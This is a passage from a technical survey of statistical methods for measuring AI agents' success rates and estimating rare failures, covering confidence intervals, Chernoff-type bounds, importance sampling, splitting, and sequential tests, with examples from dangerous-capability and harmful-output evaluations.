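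The appropriate standard depends on how many different completion probabilities the intervals have to cover. A laboratory that publishes intervals for hundreds of tasks, with success rates spread from 0 to 1, can expect about 95 percent of its Wilson intervals to contain the true rate. Someone deciding whether to deploy one workflow has a single p, probably a high one, so average coverage across other values is little help. Clopper-Pearson guarantees at least 95 percent coverage at every p, and for this decision the guarantee barely changes the lower limit. With 95 successes in 100 runs, the lower limit is 0.887 for Clopper-Pearson and 0.888 for Wilson.

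All parties agree on avoiding the Wald interval for small samples. Bowyer and colleagues accept that it works well with thousands of scores, but they decline to say how many scores make it safe, because that number depends on the true success rate, p, and the alternatives take one line of code.

### Bernstein's inequality and the price of an unknown variance

Sometimes a tester already knows that p is high, for example because every earlier version of an agent succeeded at least 95 percent of the time and the new one differs only in its wording. *Bernstein's inequality* makes use of such knowledge. Its proof follows the same route as Hoeffding's but keeps the variance, σ², in place of the worst case. For scores of 0 and 1 it gives

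Pr( |p̂ − p| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2e^( −Nε² / (2σ² + 2ε/3) )

so the number of runs is

N = ln(2/δ) × (2σ² + 2ε/3) / ε²

With p = 0.95, the variance is 0.0475. For an accuracy of 0.02 at 95 percent confidence, the bracket is 0.095 + 0.01333 = 0.10833, and N = 3.689 × 0.10833 / 0.0004, which rounds up to 1,000 runs. Hoeffding's formula requires 4,612. The tester only needs to know that p is at least 0.95, because the variance falls as p rises from there to 1.

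Without such a limit, the tester has to use the largest possible variance, 1/4. The bracket then becomes 0.5133 and N becomes 4,735, which is more than Hoeffding's number. Meggendorfer and colleagues proved that a variance of 1/4 always gives a larger N than Hoeffding's inequality does, even with Bennett's inequality, which is slightly tighter than Bernstein's.

The alternative is to estimate the variance from the same runs and pay for the possibility that this estimate is also wrong. In a version that Andreas Maurer and Massimiliano Pontil published in 2009, the margin around p̂ is

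√( 2V ln(4/δ) / N ) + 7 ln(4/δ) / (3(N − 1))

where V is the variance of the observed scores. The second term is the payment, and it dominates when N is small. For 95 successes in 100 the margin is ±0.168, worse than Hoeffding's ±0.136. For 950 in 1,000 it is ±0.031, better than Hoeffding's ±0.043. Reaching ±0.02 at that success rate takes about 1,930 runs, roughly midway on a ratio scale between Bernstein's 1,000 and Hoeffding's 4,612.

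A tester can also use a first batch of runs to estimate the variance and then choose the size of a second batch, a two-step plan that Budde and colleagues describe. Suppose 475 of 500 pilot runs succeed. The 99 percent Clopper-Pearson interval has a lower end of about 0.919, which limits the variance to about 0.074. This interval has an error chance of at most 0.01. If the second batch is allowed an error chance of 0.04, Bernstein's inequality requires about 1,590 new runs to estimate the success rate to within 0.02, for a total of about 2,090 runs. By the union bound, the overall error chance is at most 0.05.

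For plain successes and failures, estimated-variance bounds improve little or not at all on Clopper-Pearson. With no prior knowledge of p, Clopper-Pearson needs about 2,450 runs for the same accuracy. For 950 successes in 1,000 runs, its interval has a margin of about ±0.014, less than half of Maurer and Pontil's. Estimated-variance bounds are more useful for partial credit and capped costs, where the binomial formulas do not apply.

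### Kullback-Leibler divergence and the Chernoff bound

Hoeffding's derivation loses accuracy at one step, the lemma that replaces the exact expected value of the exponential with e^(s²/8). Keeping the exact value and choosing the best s gives the *Chernoff bound*. For a value a above p,

Pr( p̂ ≥ a ) ≤ e^( −N × KL(a‖p) )

and the same limit applies to Pr( p̂ ≤ a ) when a is below p. KL(a‖p) is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* between an agent that succeeds with probability a and one that succeeds with probability p:

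KL(a‖p) = a ln(a/p) + (1 − a) ln( (1 − a)/(1 − p) )

The divergence measures how much evidence a run of the first agent provides, on average, that the agent is not the second. It is zero if a = p and positive otherwise. It is never less than 2(a − p)², the exponent in Hoeffding's inequality, so the Chernoff bound is never weaker than Hoeffding's.

The divergence between two success rates five percentage points apart depends on where they lie. KL(0.55‖0.50) is 0.0050, KL(0.95‖0.90) is 0.0167, and KL(1‖0.95) is 0.0513. With Hoeffding's inequality, the value is 0.0050 for all three. Near a success rate of 1, each run therefore provides up to ten times as much evidence as the inequality implies.

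For p = 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.02, with half of the error chance allotted to each side, the Chernoff bound requires 980 runs, so Bernstein's 1,000 is close to the best possible with this kind of argument. When p is unknown, a tester can still get an interval from the bound by keeping every p for which N × KL(p̂‖p) is at most ln(2/δ). For 95 successes in 100 runs, this interval is 0.868 to 0.989, which is narrower than Hoeffding's and wider than Clopper-Pearson's. For 20 successes in 20 runs, it is 0.832 to 1, the same as Clopper-Pearson's, because the Chernoff bound is exact when every run succeeds.

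### The smallest number of runs that any method could need

The same divergence limits what any method can achieve. Suppose a method estimates p to within ε with error chance δ, whatever p is. Give it N runs from one of two agents whose completion probabilities are just over 2ε apart, on either side of one half. No estimate can be within ε of both, so the method also identifies the agent, with an error chance of at most δ. Processing the scores cannot create evidence that they do not contain. Deep, Bassamboo and Juneja (2025), in *Asymptotic Optimality Theory of Confidence Intervals of the Mean*, start from an inequality that expresses this. Applied to the two agents, it becomes

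N × KL( ½ − ε ‖ ½ + ε ) ≥ KL( 1 − δ ‖ δ )

With ε and δ both 0.05, the divergence is 0.0201 on the left and 2.65 on the right, so N is at least 133. The argument is simple but not tight. The best rule for telling these two agents apart is to check whether more than half of the runs succeeded, and even that rule needs about 270 runs to reduce the chance of error to 5 percent.

The divergence on the left is roughly 8ε², so every method in the table below needs about 25 times as many runs for an accuracy of 0.01 as for 0.05. *The Price of List Replicability* (2026) similarly proves that estimating the biases of d coins takes on the order of d/ε² tosses, even for an algorithm that uses the earlier tosses to choose which coin to toss next.

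Chen (2007), in *Exact Computation of Minimum Sample Size for Estimation of Binomial Parameters*, calculated the smallest N for which p̂ itself is accurate enough at every p. Although p can take infinitely many values, Chen proved that the coverage is lowest at one of a finite list of values, which a computer can check.

| Basis for N, at 95 percent confidence | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.01 | Coverage holds for every p |
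|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence limit for any method | 133 | 3,313 | |
| Two-agent limit for any method | about 270 | about 6,760 | |
| Wilson, worst case | 381 | 9,600 | no |
| Normal approximation, z²/(4ε²) | 385 | 9,604 | no |
| Chen's exact minimum for p̂ | 391 | 9,651 | yes |
| Clopper-Pearson, worst case | 402 | 9,701 | yes |
| Hoeffding | 738 | 18,445 | yes |
| Bernstein with variance 1/4 | 787 | 18,691 | yes |
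| Chebyshev | 2,000 | 50,000 | yes |

Clopper-Pearson requires only 11 more runs than the exact minimum at ε = 0.05 and 50 more at ε = 0.01, while Hoeffding's formula requires almost twice the minimum. The normal approximation gives a number a few runs below the minimum.

Hoeffding's disadvantage shrinks as the required confidence rises. At ε = 0.01 and 99.9 percent confidence, Chen's minimum is 27,101 runs and Hoeffding's number is 38,005, a ratio of 1.4 instead of 1.9. Deep and colleagues show that, as δ approaches zero, no interval with guaranteed coverage can rule out any part of the range from 0 to 1 if N grows more slowly than ln(1/δ). If N grows in proportion to ln(1/δ), intervals built from Kullback-Leibler divergence attain the smallest possible width.

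*A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means* (Ming, Ramdas and colleagues, 2026) proves that Norbert Gaffke's interval also attains this width, and that at a fixed confidence level it becomes as narrow as the normal approximation when N is large. For scores of 0 and 1, Gaffke's interval has the same endpoints as the Clopper-Pearson interval. In the paper's simulations with p = 0.5 and 1,000 runs, its average width was 0.063, against 0.062 for the normal approximation and 0.086 for Hoeffding's interval. Gaffke's interval also works for partial credit, where its coverage was a conjecture until it was proved in 2026. For 100 scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, its average width was 0.122, against 0.272 for Hoeffding's.

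As δ shrinks, the number of runs Hoeffding's formula requires approaches the theoretical limit for an agent near p = 0.5, but not for a reliable agent. For example, if p is 0.95 and the interval has to exclude 0.93, the limit for very small δ is about ln(1/δ)/0.0034 runs, while Hoeffding's formula requires ln(2/δ)/0.0008, more than four times as many.

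## Very rare successes and very rare failures

Suppose an agent completes a task once in 1,000 runs on average, so p is 0.001, and a tester wants an estimate within ε = 0.05 of p. The tester could meet this requirement by reporting 0 without running the agent. An estimate of 0.05 would also meet it, despite being fifty times too high. Over the 738 runs that Hoeffding's inequality requires, the agent has about a 48 percent chance of never succeeding.

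Small probabilities matter when a system runs often. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, a fault that affects one message in a million would occur 2,500 times a day, and one that affects one in a thousand would occur 2.5 million times, but an estimate accurate only to within 0.05 cannot distinguish these two rates.

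### Relative error

The *relative error* of an estimate is its distance from p divided by p. A tester who wants the estimate within 20 percent of p, whatever p is, sets a relative accuracy r = 0.2 and requires

Pr( |p̂ − p| > rp ) ≤ δ

The relative standard error of p̂ is its standard error divided by p, or √( (1 − p)/(Np) ). For small p this is close to 1/√(Np), where Np is the expected number of successes. The relative error therefore depends mainly on the number of successes, and getting it down to 10 percent takes about 100 of them. For an event with a chance of one in a billion, this takes about 10¹¹ runs, as Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*.

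The *multiplicative Chernoff bound* gives a guaranteed number of runs. It follows from the Chernoff bound with Kullback-Leibler divergence, by setting the overestimate a to (1 + r)p. The second term of the divergence is then at least −rp, because ln x is never less than 1 − 1/x. This leaves

KL( (1 + r)p ‖ p ) ≥ p × ( (1 + r) ln(1 + r) − r )

For r between 0 and 1, the bracket is at least r²/3. The same steps for underestimates give r²/2, which is larger, so r²/3 covers both sides. By the union bound,

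Pr( |p̂ − p| ≥ rp ) ≤ 2e^(−Npr²/3)

and the number of runs is

N = 3 ln(2/δ) / (r²p)

For p = 0.01, r = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, the numerator is 11.067 and the denominator is 0.0004, which gives 27,667 runs. Hoeffding's inequality with ε = 0.002 guarantees the same accuracy but requires 461,110 runs.

| Completion probability p | Runs by the multiplicative Chernoff bound | Runs by Hoeffding's inequality | Expected successes under the Chernoff bound |
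|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,767 | 4,612 | 277 |
| 0.01 | 27,667 | 461,110 | 277 |
| 0.001 | 276,666 | 46.1 million | 277 |

The Chernoff number is proportional to 1/p and Hoeffding's to 1/p², so the gap widens as the event becomes rarer. The Chernoff number is still conservative. Using the exact bracketed expression instead of r²/3 reduces it from 27,667 to about 19,640, and the normal approximation, which has no guarantee, gives about 9,500.

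The formula contains p, which the tester does not know. But the expected number of successes is the same in every row, so the tester can fix that number instead and run the agent until it reaches it. Paul Dagum, Richard Karp, Michael Luby and Sheldon Ross published a rule of this kind in 2000. For 20 percent relative error at 95 percent confidence, the tester stops at the 319th success and estimates p as roughly 319 divided by the number of runs. That takes 31,900 runs on average if p is 0.01 and 319,000 if p is 0.001.

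Mark Huber's 2017 method needs only about 100 successes for the same guarantee. It draws a random waiting time for each run from an exponential distribution and uses the total time up to the last success in place of the number of runs. The ratio of the estimate to p then has the same known distribution for every p, so the required number of successes doesn't have to allow for a worst-case p.

Neither method stops if the agent cannot do the task at all, so the tester needs to cap the number of runs. If the agent reaches the cap without a success, the tester can only put an upper limit on p.

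### The rule of three

The same question comes up for a reliable agent that has never failed. Let q be the chance that a run fails. The chance that N runs all succeed is (1 − q)^N. If q were large, a clean record would be improbable, so the tester can rule out every q for which this chance is below δ. The largest value left solves

(1 − q)^N = δ

For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so the limit is about ln(1/δ)/N. At 95 percent confidence, ln(1/δ) is ln 20, or about 2.996, which gives the *rule of three*: after N runs without a failure, the chance of failure is at most about 3/N.

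The exact equation requires ln 0.05 / ln 0.99, rounded up to 299, runs without a failure to support a completion probability of at least 99 percent with 95 percent confidence. A completion probability of at least 99.9 percent requires 2,995. The lower limit of a one-sided Clopper-Pearson interval gives the same numbers.

The one-sided Hoeffding inequality, which allows for the worst-case variance, would require ln 20 / (2 × 0.01²), or 14,979, runs for the 99 percent case.

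A single failure makes the test longer. The tester now has to rule out every q for which zero or one failure would be likely enough, so the limit solves

(1 − q)^N + Nq(1 − q)^(N − 1) = δ

With q = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this raises the number of runs from 299 to 473.

| Failures in the test | Runs to support at least 99 percent | Runs to support at least 99.9 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 |
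| 1 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 628 | 6,294 |

A good agent often fails a short test. An agent with a true completion probability of 99.9 percent has only a 74 percent chance of passing a test that requires 299 runs without a failure. It has a 92 percent chance of passing a test that allows at most one failure in 473 runs, so a tester who can run the longer test may prefer it.

The tester has to choose the row before the first run. Suppose a tester plans 299 runs, sees one failure, and extends the test to 473. An agent whose completion probability is exactly 99 percent has a 5.0 percent chance of passing at 299 runs and a further 2.6 percent chance of passing after the extension. The total chance of error is therefore 7.6 percent, although either test alone would keep it at 5 percent.

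The same rule applies to very rare successes, with successes and failures swapped. If an agent fails all 299 attempts at a dangerous task, its chance of success is at most 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Supporting a limit of one in a million would take about three million failed attempts, which is impractical for tasks that last hours. Several methods are meant to estimate such small probabilities with fewer runs.

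### Milestones and expert help

A task that an agent almost never completes may consist of steps that it sometimes completes. Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind made use of this in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). They divide a task into milestones that the agent must pass in order, and start it at each milestone as if it had already passed the earlier ones. The estimate for the whole task is the product of the observed success rates:

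p̂ = p̂₁ × p̂₂ × … × p̂_k

Suppose a task has two milestones and the agent passes each with chance 1/20, so it completes the task with chance 1/400. In 100 full runs, about 95 end at the first milestone, and there is a 78 percent chance that none completes the task. For roughly the same money, the tester could make 100 attempts at each milestone and expect five successes at each. Multiplying the two measured success rates then gives an estimate with about a tenth of the variance of the success rate from full runs.

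Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested the method on ten tasks that an agent could complete often enough for them to check the method's estimates. They ran the agent 100 times on each full task and 100 times on each milestone. When they counted a full run as a success only if the agent submitted every milestone correctly and in order, the true success rate fell inside the method's 97.5 percent interval for nine of the ten tasks.

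When Højmark and colleagues graded only the final answer, which is what a user cares about in practice, the milestone estimate was too low for all ten tasks, and for seven of them the observed rate lay outside the interval. In one task, on calculating quantities of freon, the estimate was 55.6 percent and the agent succeeded in 91 percent of runs. In the hardest task, the estimate was 0.1 percent and the observed rate was 3 percent. Agents can skip a milestone, pass milestones in another order or find a different route. The product of the milestone success rates leaves out all of these successes, however many times each milestone is attempted.

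Phuong and colleagues use a second method, *expert best-of-N*, when an agent makes no progress at a milestone. At each step, the model writes several continuations, and the software ranks them by the probability the model assigned to each. A human expert picks the highest-ranked one that seems to make progress. Picking the continuation at rank i multiplies the estimate by 1/(i(i + 1)), which is 1/2 for the first, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third.

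This method underestimated success even more. Højmark and colleagues used 16 continuations per step and three expert-guided runs per task, and the estimates showed little correlation with the true rates. On a simple task that required doubling a number repeatedly, the agent succeeded 96 percent of the time, but the estimate was 0.4 percent. The factor for each step never exceeds 1/2, even when almost any continuation would work, so ten easy steps bring the estimate down to about 0.1 percent. Rescaling can't fix this, because adding trivial steps to a task lowers the estimate but barely changes the agent's real chance of success.

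Both methods reduce variance, but they err toward low estimates. This is dangerous when the task is something an agent should not be able to do, because the agent would seem safer than it is.

Sometimes the agent fails every attempt at every milestone. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculated what such a record implies about an agent that keeps trying. If the agent has failed ten attempts at each of four milestones, the record still allows, at 97.5 percent confidence, a success chance of about 0.088 at every milestone. The product of these four chances is 0.00006. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, the record supports a completion probability of at most 1 percent for up to 169 attempts, counting each try at a single milestone as one attempt. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the record supports that limit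 for only 10 attempts.

The result assumes that, whatever has happened before, the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone in real use than from the prepared starting point. The test provides no evidence for this assumption, and an agent that learns from its failed attempts would violate it.

### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* replaces the simulation with an altered one in which the rare event is common, and then corrects for the alteration. Each run gets a weight:

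w = (chance of this run in the original simulation) / (chance of this run in the altered simulation)

The estimate is the average of weight times score:

p̂ = (w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + … + w_N X_N) / N

It is unbiased as long as the altered simulation can produce every run in which the event occurs.

In the three-subtask workflow, the first attempts at the subtasks fail with chances 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Suppose the budget is ample and the rare event is that all three first attempts fail, which has a chance of 0.006. In the altered simulation, each first attempt fails with chance 0.5, so the event has a chance of 0.125. Each run where it occurs has a weight of 0.006/0.125 = 0.048. If the event occurs in 130 of 1,000 altered runs, the estimate is 130 × 0.048 / 1,000 = 0.00624. The relative standard error is 8 percent, compared with 41 percent for 1,000 ordinary runs, so ordinary simulation would need about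 24 times as many runs to be as precise.

This example works well because the event can happen in only one way, so all the weights are equal. Suppose instead that an agent deletes the wrong file in 0.1 percent of runs: 0.01 percent because it misreads the instruction, and 0.09 percent because it relies on an outdated list of files. An altered simulation makes the misreading happen in half of all runs, but accidentally reduces reliance on the outdated list to 0.01 percent. A run with the misreading now has a weight of 0.0002, and a run with the outdated list has a weight of 9.

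In 1,000 altered runs, about 500 end in a misreading, and together they contribute 0.0001 to the estimate. There is a 90 percent chance that no run involves the outdated list. The estimate is then about 0.0001, a tenth of the true value, and the tester can't detect the error from the data, which contain hundreds of events with identical weights. If one run does involve the outdated list, that run alone adds 0.009, and the estimate rises to 0.0091, about nine times the true value.

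Yang and colleagues separate the two sources of error. If the event occurs in a share s of altered runs, the variance of the estimate, divided by p², is

( (1 − s)/s + D/s ) / N

where D measures how unevenly the alteration raises the chances of the different routes to the event. D is zero if it raises them all by the same factor, as in the workflow. In the file example, the part in brackets is about 8,100. The corresponding number for ordinary simulation is 999, so the altered simulation is eight times worse than no alteration, even though half its runs contain the event.

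Uneven weights are hard to avoid with language models, because a passage's weight is the product of one ratio per token. If the two models' probabilities differ by 1 percent at every token in the same direction, the weight changes by a factor of 1.6 over 50 tokens and by a factor of about 21,000 over 1,000 tokens.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling to estimate the probability of harmful answers. Yang and colleagues report that, for probabilities around one in 10,000, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary simulation. They point out that it requires examples of the harmful behavior beforehand, which are hard to collect when the behavior is much rarer.

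Yang and colleagues instead train a copy of the model to produce the event more often, with a penalty for departing from the original. They tested this on 319 events, most of them harmless, such as a particular token appearing in a passage of 10 to 50 tokens. For these events they could calculate accurate reference probabilities, some as low as one in a billion, from the next-token probabilities the model assigns during ordinary runs. They tested the method on two models that are small by current standards, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters.

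The accuracy target was loose, requiring only that 95 percent of estimates be within a factor of ten of the truth. For 50-token passages and single-token events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, the method needed about 1,100 samples and ordinary simulation needed 92 million. Training the copy took another 38,400 passages for each event. Including that training, the method used about 950 times less computation than ordinary simulation.

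The method saved less computation on more complicated events. When three words had to appear in a set order, it reduced computation by at most a factor of 35. For the most common of these events, which occurs about once in 386 passages, the method used about 60 times as much computation as ordinary simulation because of the training it required. These results do not establish that the method would work for agents, because an agent's run can contain thousands of tokens and many routes to the same failure.

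### Splitting

*Splitting* keeps the original model and changes which partial runs continue. The simulation pauses at checkpoints, copies the partial runs that look promising and drops some of the others. In one version, multilevel splitting, a score measures how close a run is to the event, and the estimate is a product over rising levels of that score:

p = Pr(reach level 1) × Pr(reach level 2, given level 1) × … × Pr(event, given the last level)

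An event with a chance of one in a million then becomes six steps, each with a chance of one in ten. The formula resembles the one for milestones, but a run can reach a given score by any route, so the tester does not have to prescribe one.

The weighted ensemble, a version that physicists introduced in 1996, gives each partial run a weight and keeps each group's total weight constant. Suppose 100 partial runs each have a weight of 0.01. At the checkpoint, 5 look promising and 95 do not, so the groups have total weights of 0.05 and 0.95. The simulation continues 50 copies from each group. Each promising copy has a weight of 0.05/50 = 0.001, and each of the others has a weight of 0.95/50 = 0.019. If 10 promising copies end in the event and no others do, the estimate is 10 × 0.001 = 0.01. At that probability, the original 100 runs would have produced one event on average without splitting.

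The estimate is unbiased however the simulation groups the runs, as Liu and colleagues prove for language models. A poor grouping only increases the variance, but can increase it a lot. They tested several groupings by estimating the probability that a children's story written by a model with 33 million parameters would turn toxic. They used 14,336 samples for each estimate and repeated each test with 40 random seeds.

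- Grouping at random was about five times less efficient than ordinary simulation, and 91 percent of the estimates were zero.
- Grouping by the toxicity score of the unfinished story was also less efficient, by a factor of about 2.6, because early text rarely shows where a story is going.
- Grouping by the model's internal activity at first and by the score later was about twice as efficient as ordinary simulation in the best two configurations.

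The average estimates in the best configurations were within 1 to 4 percent of the reference value, 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. That agreement is partly luck, because the reference value has a relative standard error of about 28 percent. It came from 1,048,576 ordinary samples, only about 13 of which were toxic stories. Individual estimates also varied widely, with a standard deviation about 1.6 times their average.

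Liu and colleagues also tested a model with 8 billion parameters on harmful requests. The events were more common, with reference probabilities between 0.25 and 3.8 percent, and each estimate used 1,024 samples. In three categories of harm, the average estimates from the weighted ensemble were off by 14 to 26 percent, compared with 31 to 129 percent for the method from *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. This is modest evidence because each test used five seeds.

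Splitting has a clearer advantage over importance sampling when the definition of the event changes after the samples are drawn. In another story test, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold and reused the old samples. At the lowest threshold, importance sampling gave an estimate 58 percent too low, because the altered model's samples were concentrated on the original event. The weighted-ensemble estimates differed from the reference by 1 to 14 percent.

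In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) applied multilevel splitting to the internal activity of transformers with one, two and four layers. They estimated the probability that a model's most likely next token would be a particular one, for tokens where this probability was between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, splitting was more accurate than the strongest competing method for two of the three models and nearly tied for the other. The competing method tends to overestimate, so it could score better when underestimates counted much more, and a tester looking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer it.

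To split an agent's run, the tester has to copy everything the run has changed, including files, open programs and the state of any outside service. This is easy in a fully simulated environment and feasible in a sealed container, but impossible once the agent has emailed a real person.

### Forecasting from the worst cases observed

The methods so far estimate the chance of an event for one task or prompt. But users of a released model will send far more prompts than the company can test, and the most dangerous one may not be among those it tried. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the worst prompts in a small test to estimate how bad the worst prompt will be after release.

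They first measure, for each test prompt, the probability that it produces the unwanted behavior. This can be small but positive even if the model refuses nearly every time. *Extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests how the highest of these probabilities should grow as the number of prompts increases. For a prompt with probability p, define the score

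ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The method assumes that ln S(ψ) is linear in ψ for high scores, where S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to higher scores.

For example, suppose that one prompt in 100 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁴ and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 10⁻³. The size of the exponent shrinks from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75. Under the straight-line assumption, it shrinks by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts. One prompt in 10,000 should have a probability of at least 10⁻²·²⁵, or 0.6 percent, and one in 100,000 should have at least 2 percent.

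Jones and colleagues tested the method on prompts that asked for dangerous chemical or biological information. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all test sizes, 72 percent were. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, while a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores was too low 72 percent of the time. The forecasts covered at most about a thousand times as many prompts as the test, far fewer than the billions a popular model receives.

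*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) identifies two assumptions behind these forecasts. The first is that the line stays nearly straight all the way to the scores that matter, which is false for several common distributions, including the normal. The second is that the test prompts include the kinds of prompt that score highest in real use. Suppose one prompt in 20,000 belongs to an especially dangerous kind. A test of 900 prompts has only a 4 percent chance of including one, while a test of 90,000 has a 99 percent chance. A line fitted without any such prompts would describe only the other kinds, and the forecast could be far too low. In the paper's experiment with natural prompts, the highest scores in the larger set were above the fitted line.

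The forecast also requires that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues did not test the forecast on prompts from a different distribution, and they note that people trying to misuse a model may adapt their prompts.

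## Stopping a test as soon as the evidence suffices

The formulas so far require the tester to choose the number of runs in advance, which can be wasteful. Suppose a buyer needs a completion probability of at least 0.8 and plans 738 runs, and the agent succeeds in all of the first 60. The other 678 runs would cost about $970 at $1.43 each and are very unlikely to change the decision. But a tester who stops when the results look convincing loses the guarantee that the formulas provide.

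### How repeated looks break an ordinary interval

Suppose p is exactly 0.8. A tester computes a 95 percent interval after every 100 runs and stops as soon as the interval excludes 0.8. Each look, taken alone, has about a 5 percent chance of wrongly excluding 0.8, so the chance of at least one error grows with the number of looks. In 1969, Peter Armitage, Klim McPherson and B. C. Rowe calculated that, for normally distributed data, this chance is 14 percent after five equally spaced looks and 19 percent after ten. If the tester keeps looking indefinitely, an error is certain, because random fluctuations in p̂ eventually exceed any fixed number of standard errors.

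In *AV-AIVAT*, Li, Chen and Huang (2026) simulated a leaderboard of poker agents whose operators repeatedly checked an ordinary confidence interval and stopped the first time the result was favorable. When there was no real difference, the operators still reported one for 61 percent of the entries.

Even when a tester stops because the interval is narrow enough, rather than because it supports a particular verdict, the results influence when the test stops, since the width of most intervals depends on p̂. Suppose a tester recomputes the 95 percent Clopper-Pearson interval, which is reliable for a fixed number of runs, after every run until it is at most 0.10 wide. If every run succeeds, the test stops after 36 runs with an interval of 0.903 to 1. If exactly one of the first 36 runs fails and no others do, it stops after 54 runs with a lower end of 0.901. An agent with p = 0.9 produces one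 of these two records 3.6 percent of the time, and both intervals lie entirely above p. A 95 percent Clopper-Pearson interval should err in that direction at most 2.5 percent of the time.

Budde and colleagues calculated the coverage of this sequential Clopper-Pearson rule at a nominal 90 percent and found that it falls below 90 percent for some values of p. So does the coverage of the Chow-Robbins rule, which stops once the Wald interval is narrow enough. Chow and Robbins proved that their rule's coverage approaches the stated level as the required width shrinks to zero, but the proof does not guarantee that level at any particular width. When Budde and colleagues applied the Chow-Robbins rule to average rewards instead of success rates, coverage fell further short, with a low of 72 percent across 44 test cases at a nominal 95 percent.

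Of the ten surveyed simulation tools that let users specify an accuracy, only two used a sound method by default. Both calculate the number of runs in advance from the Okamoto bound. Using a stricter confidence level each time the results are checked can repair the stopping rule, but finding the right level is already very hard for tests of 100 to 1,000 runs.

### The sequential probability ratio test

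Abraham Wald developed a test for this purpose during the Second World War. His *sequential probability ratio test* decides between two values of p and stops as soon as the results favor one of them strongly enough. For a choice between 0.9 and 0.8, with a 5 percent chance of error in each direction, it works like this:

1. Start with a ratio of 1.
2. Run the agent once. After a success, multiply the ratio by 0.9/0.8 = 1.125. After a failure, multiply it by 0.1/0.2 = 0.5.
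3. If the ratio is at least 0.95/0.05 = 19, stop and choose 0.9.
4. If the ratio is at most 1/19, stop and choose 0.8.
5. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

The ratio measures how many times more probable the results are if p is 0.9 than if it is 0.8. The test can end after 25 straight successes or 5 straight failures. Each failure cancels about six successes, so if only runs 12 and 30 fail, the test ends in favor of 0.9 after run 39.

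The limits control the errors because every sequence of results that ends at 19 or above is at least 19 times as probable under p = 0.9 as under p = 0.8. These sequences have a total probability of at most 1 under p = 0.9, so the chance of choosing 0.9 when p is 0.8 is at most 1/19, or 5.3 percent. The same argument covers the opposite error, and the two error chances add up to at most 10 percent. A tester who needs each chance to be at most 5 percent can use limits of 20 and 1/20.

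Logarithms give the average length of the test. A success adds ln 1.125 = 0.1178 to the logarithm of the ratio, and a failure subtracts ln 2 = 0.6931. If p is 0.9, the average change per run is

0.9 × 0.1178 − 0.1 × 0.6931 = 0.0367

If p is 0.9, the test stops near ln 19 = 2.944 about 95 percent of the time and near −2.944 about 5 percent of the time, so the logarithm at the end averages 0.9 × 2.944 = 2.650. Dividing this by the average change per run, 0.0367, gives about 72 runs. If p is 0.8, the average change is −0.0444 per run, and the test takes about 60 runs. The true averages are a few runs higher because the last step usually overshoots the limit.

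A test with a fixed number of runs and the same error chances needs about 133. In 1948, Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no test with error chances as low as those of Wald's sequential test needs fewer runs on average at either of the two values.

The true p may differ from both values. If it is above 0.9 or below 0.8, the chance of error is smaller than 5 percent and the test is usually shorter. The $5 workflow, with p = 0.9324, would take about 46 runs on average. If p is between 0.8 and 0.9, the test gives no useful guarantee about which value it will choose. At p = 0.855 the ratio has no tendency to rise or fall, so the choice is close to a coin flip. Tests there average only about 106 runs, but more than a quarter take more than 133, and there is no maximum. Budde and colleagues therefore count the test as sound only if the user accepts either answer for values in between. Someone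 who cares about the difference between 0.84 and 0.86 has to choose closer values, which makes the test longer.

*AgentAssay* uses Wald's test to check whether a change to an agent's prompt, tools or model has made the agent worse. In its worked example, the test checks for a fall in the chance of success from 0.9 to 0.8, with error chances of 5 and 10 percent. The paper reports that the test takes an average of 52 runs if the agent is unchanged and 34 if it has become worse, but its own formulas give about 54 in both cases. That is still roughly half of the 109 runs it calculates for a test with a fixed number of runs.

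The paper reports a larger saving in its experiments, which used 22 runs instead of 100, or 78 percent fewer. But the agents succeeded on every run, so each test reached a passing verdict in the fewest runs possible. Testing an agent that occasionally fails would take more runs. The success rate also never dropped, so the experiments do not measure how often the shorter test would miss a drop.

The paper's headline saving of 100 percent comes instead from reusing recorded runs. A tester can search old records for broken rules or unused tools without running the agent again. But records of an old version don't show how often a new one succeeds. *AgentAssay* acknowledges that old runs can serve as the baseline but the new version needs new runs.

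### Confidence sequences

Wald's test produces a decision but no interval for p. A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one after each run, that all contain p simultaneously with the stated confidence. A tester can therefore check the interval after every run and stop for any reason, such as running out of budget, and the last interval is still valid.

The union bound gives a simple one. The tester divides the total error chance δ among the runs, giving run n a share of

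δ / (n(n + 1)) = δ × ( 1/n − 1/(n + 1) )

When these shares are added up, everything cancels except the first term, so the total is δ however long the test lasts. Using each share in Hoeffding's inequality gives a half-width after n runs of

√( ln( 2n(n + 1)/δ ) / (2n) )

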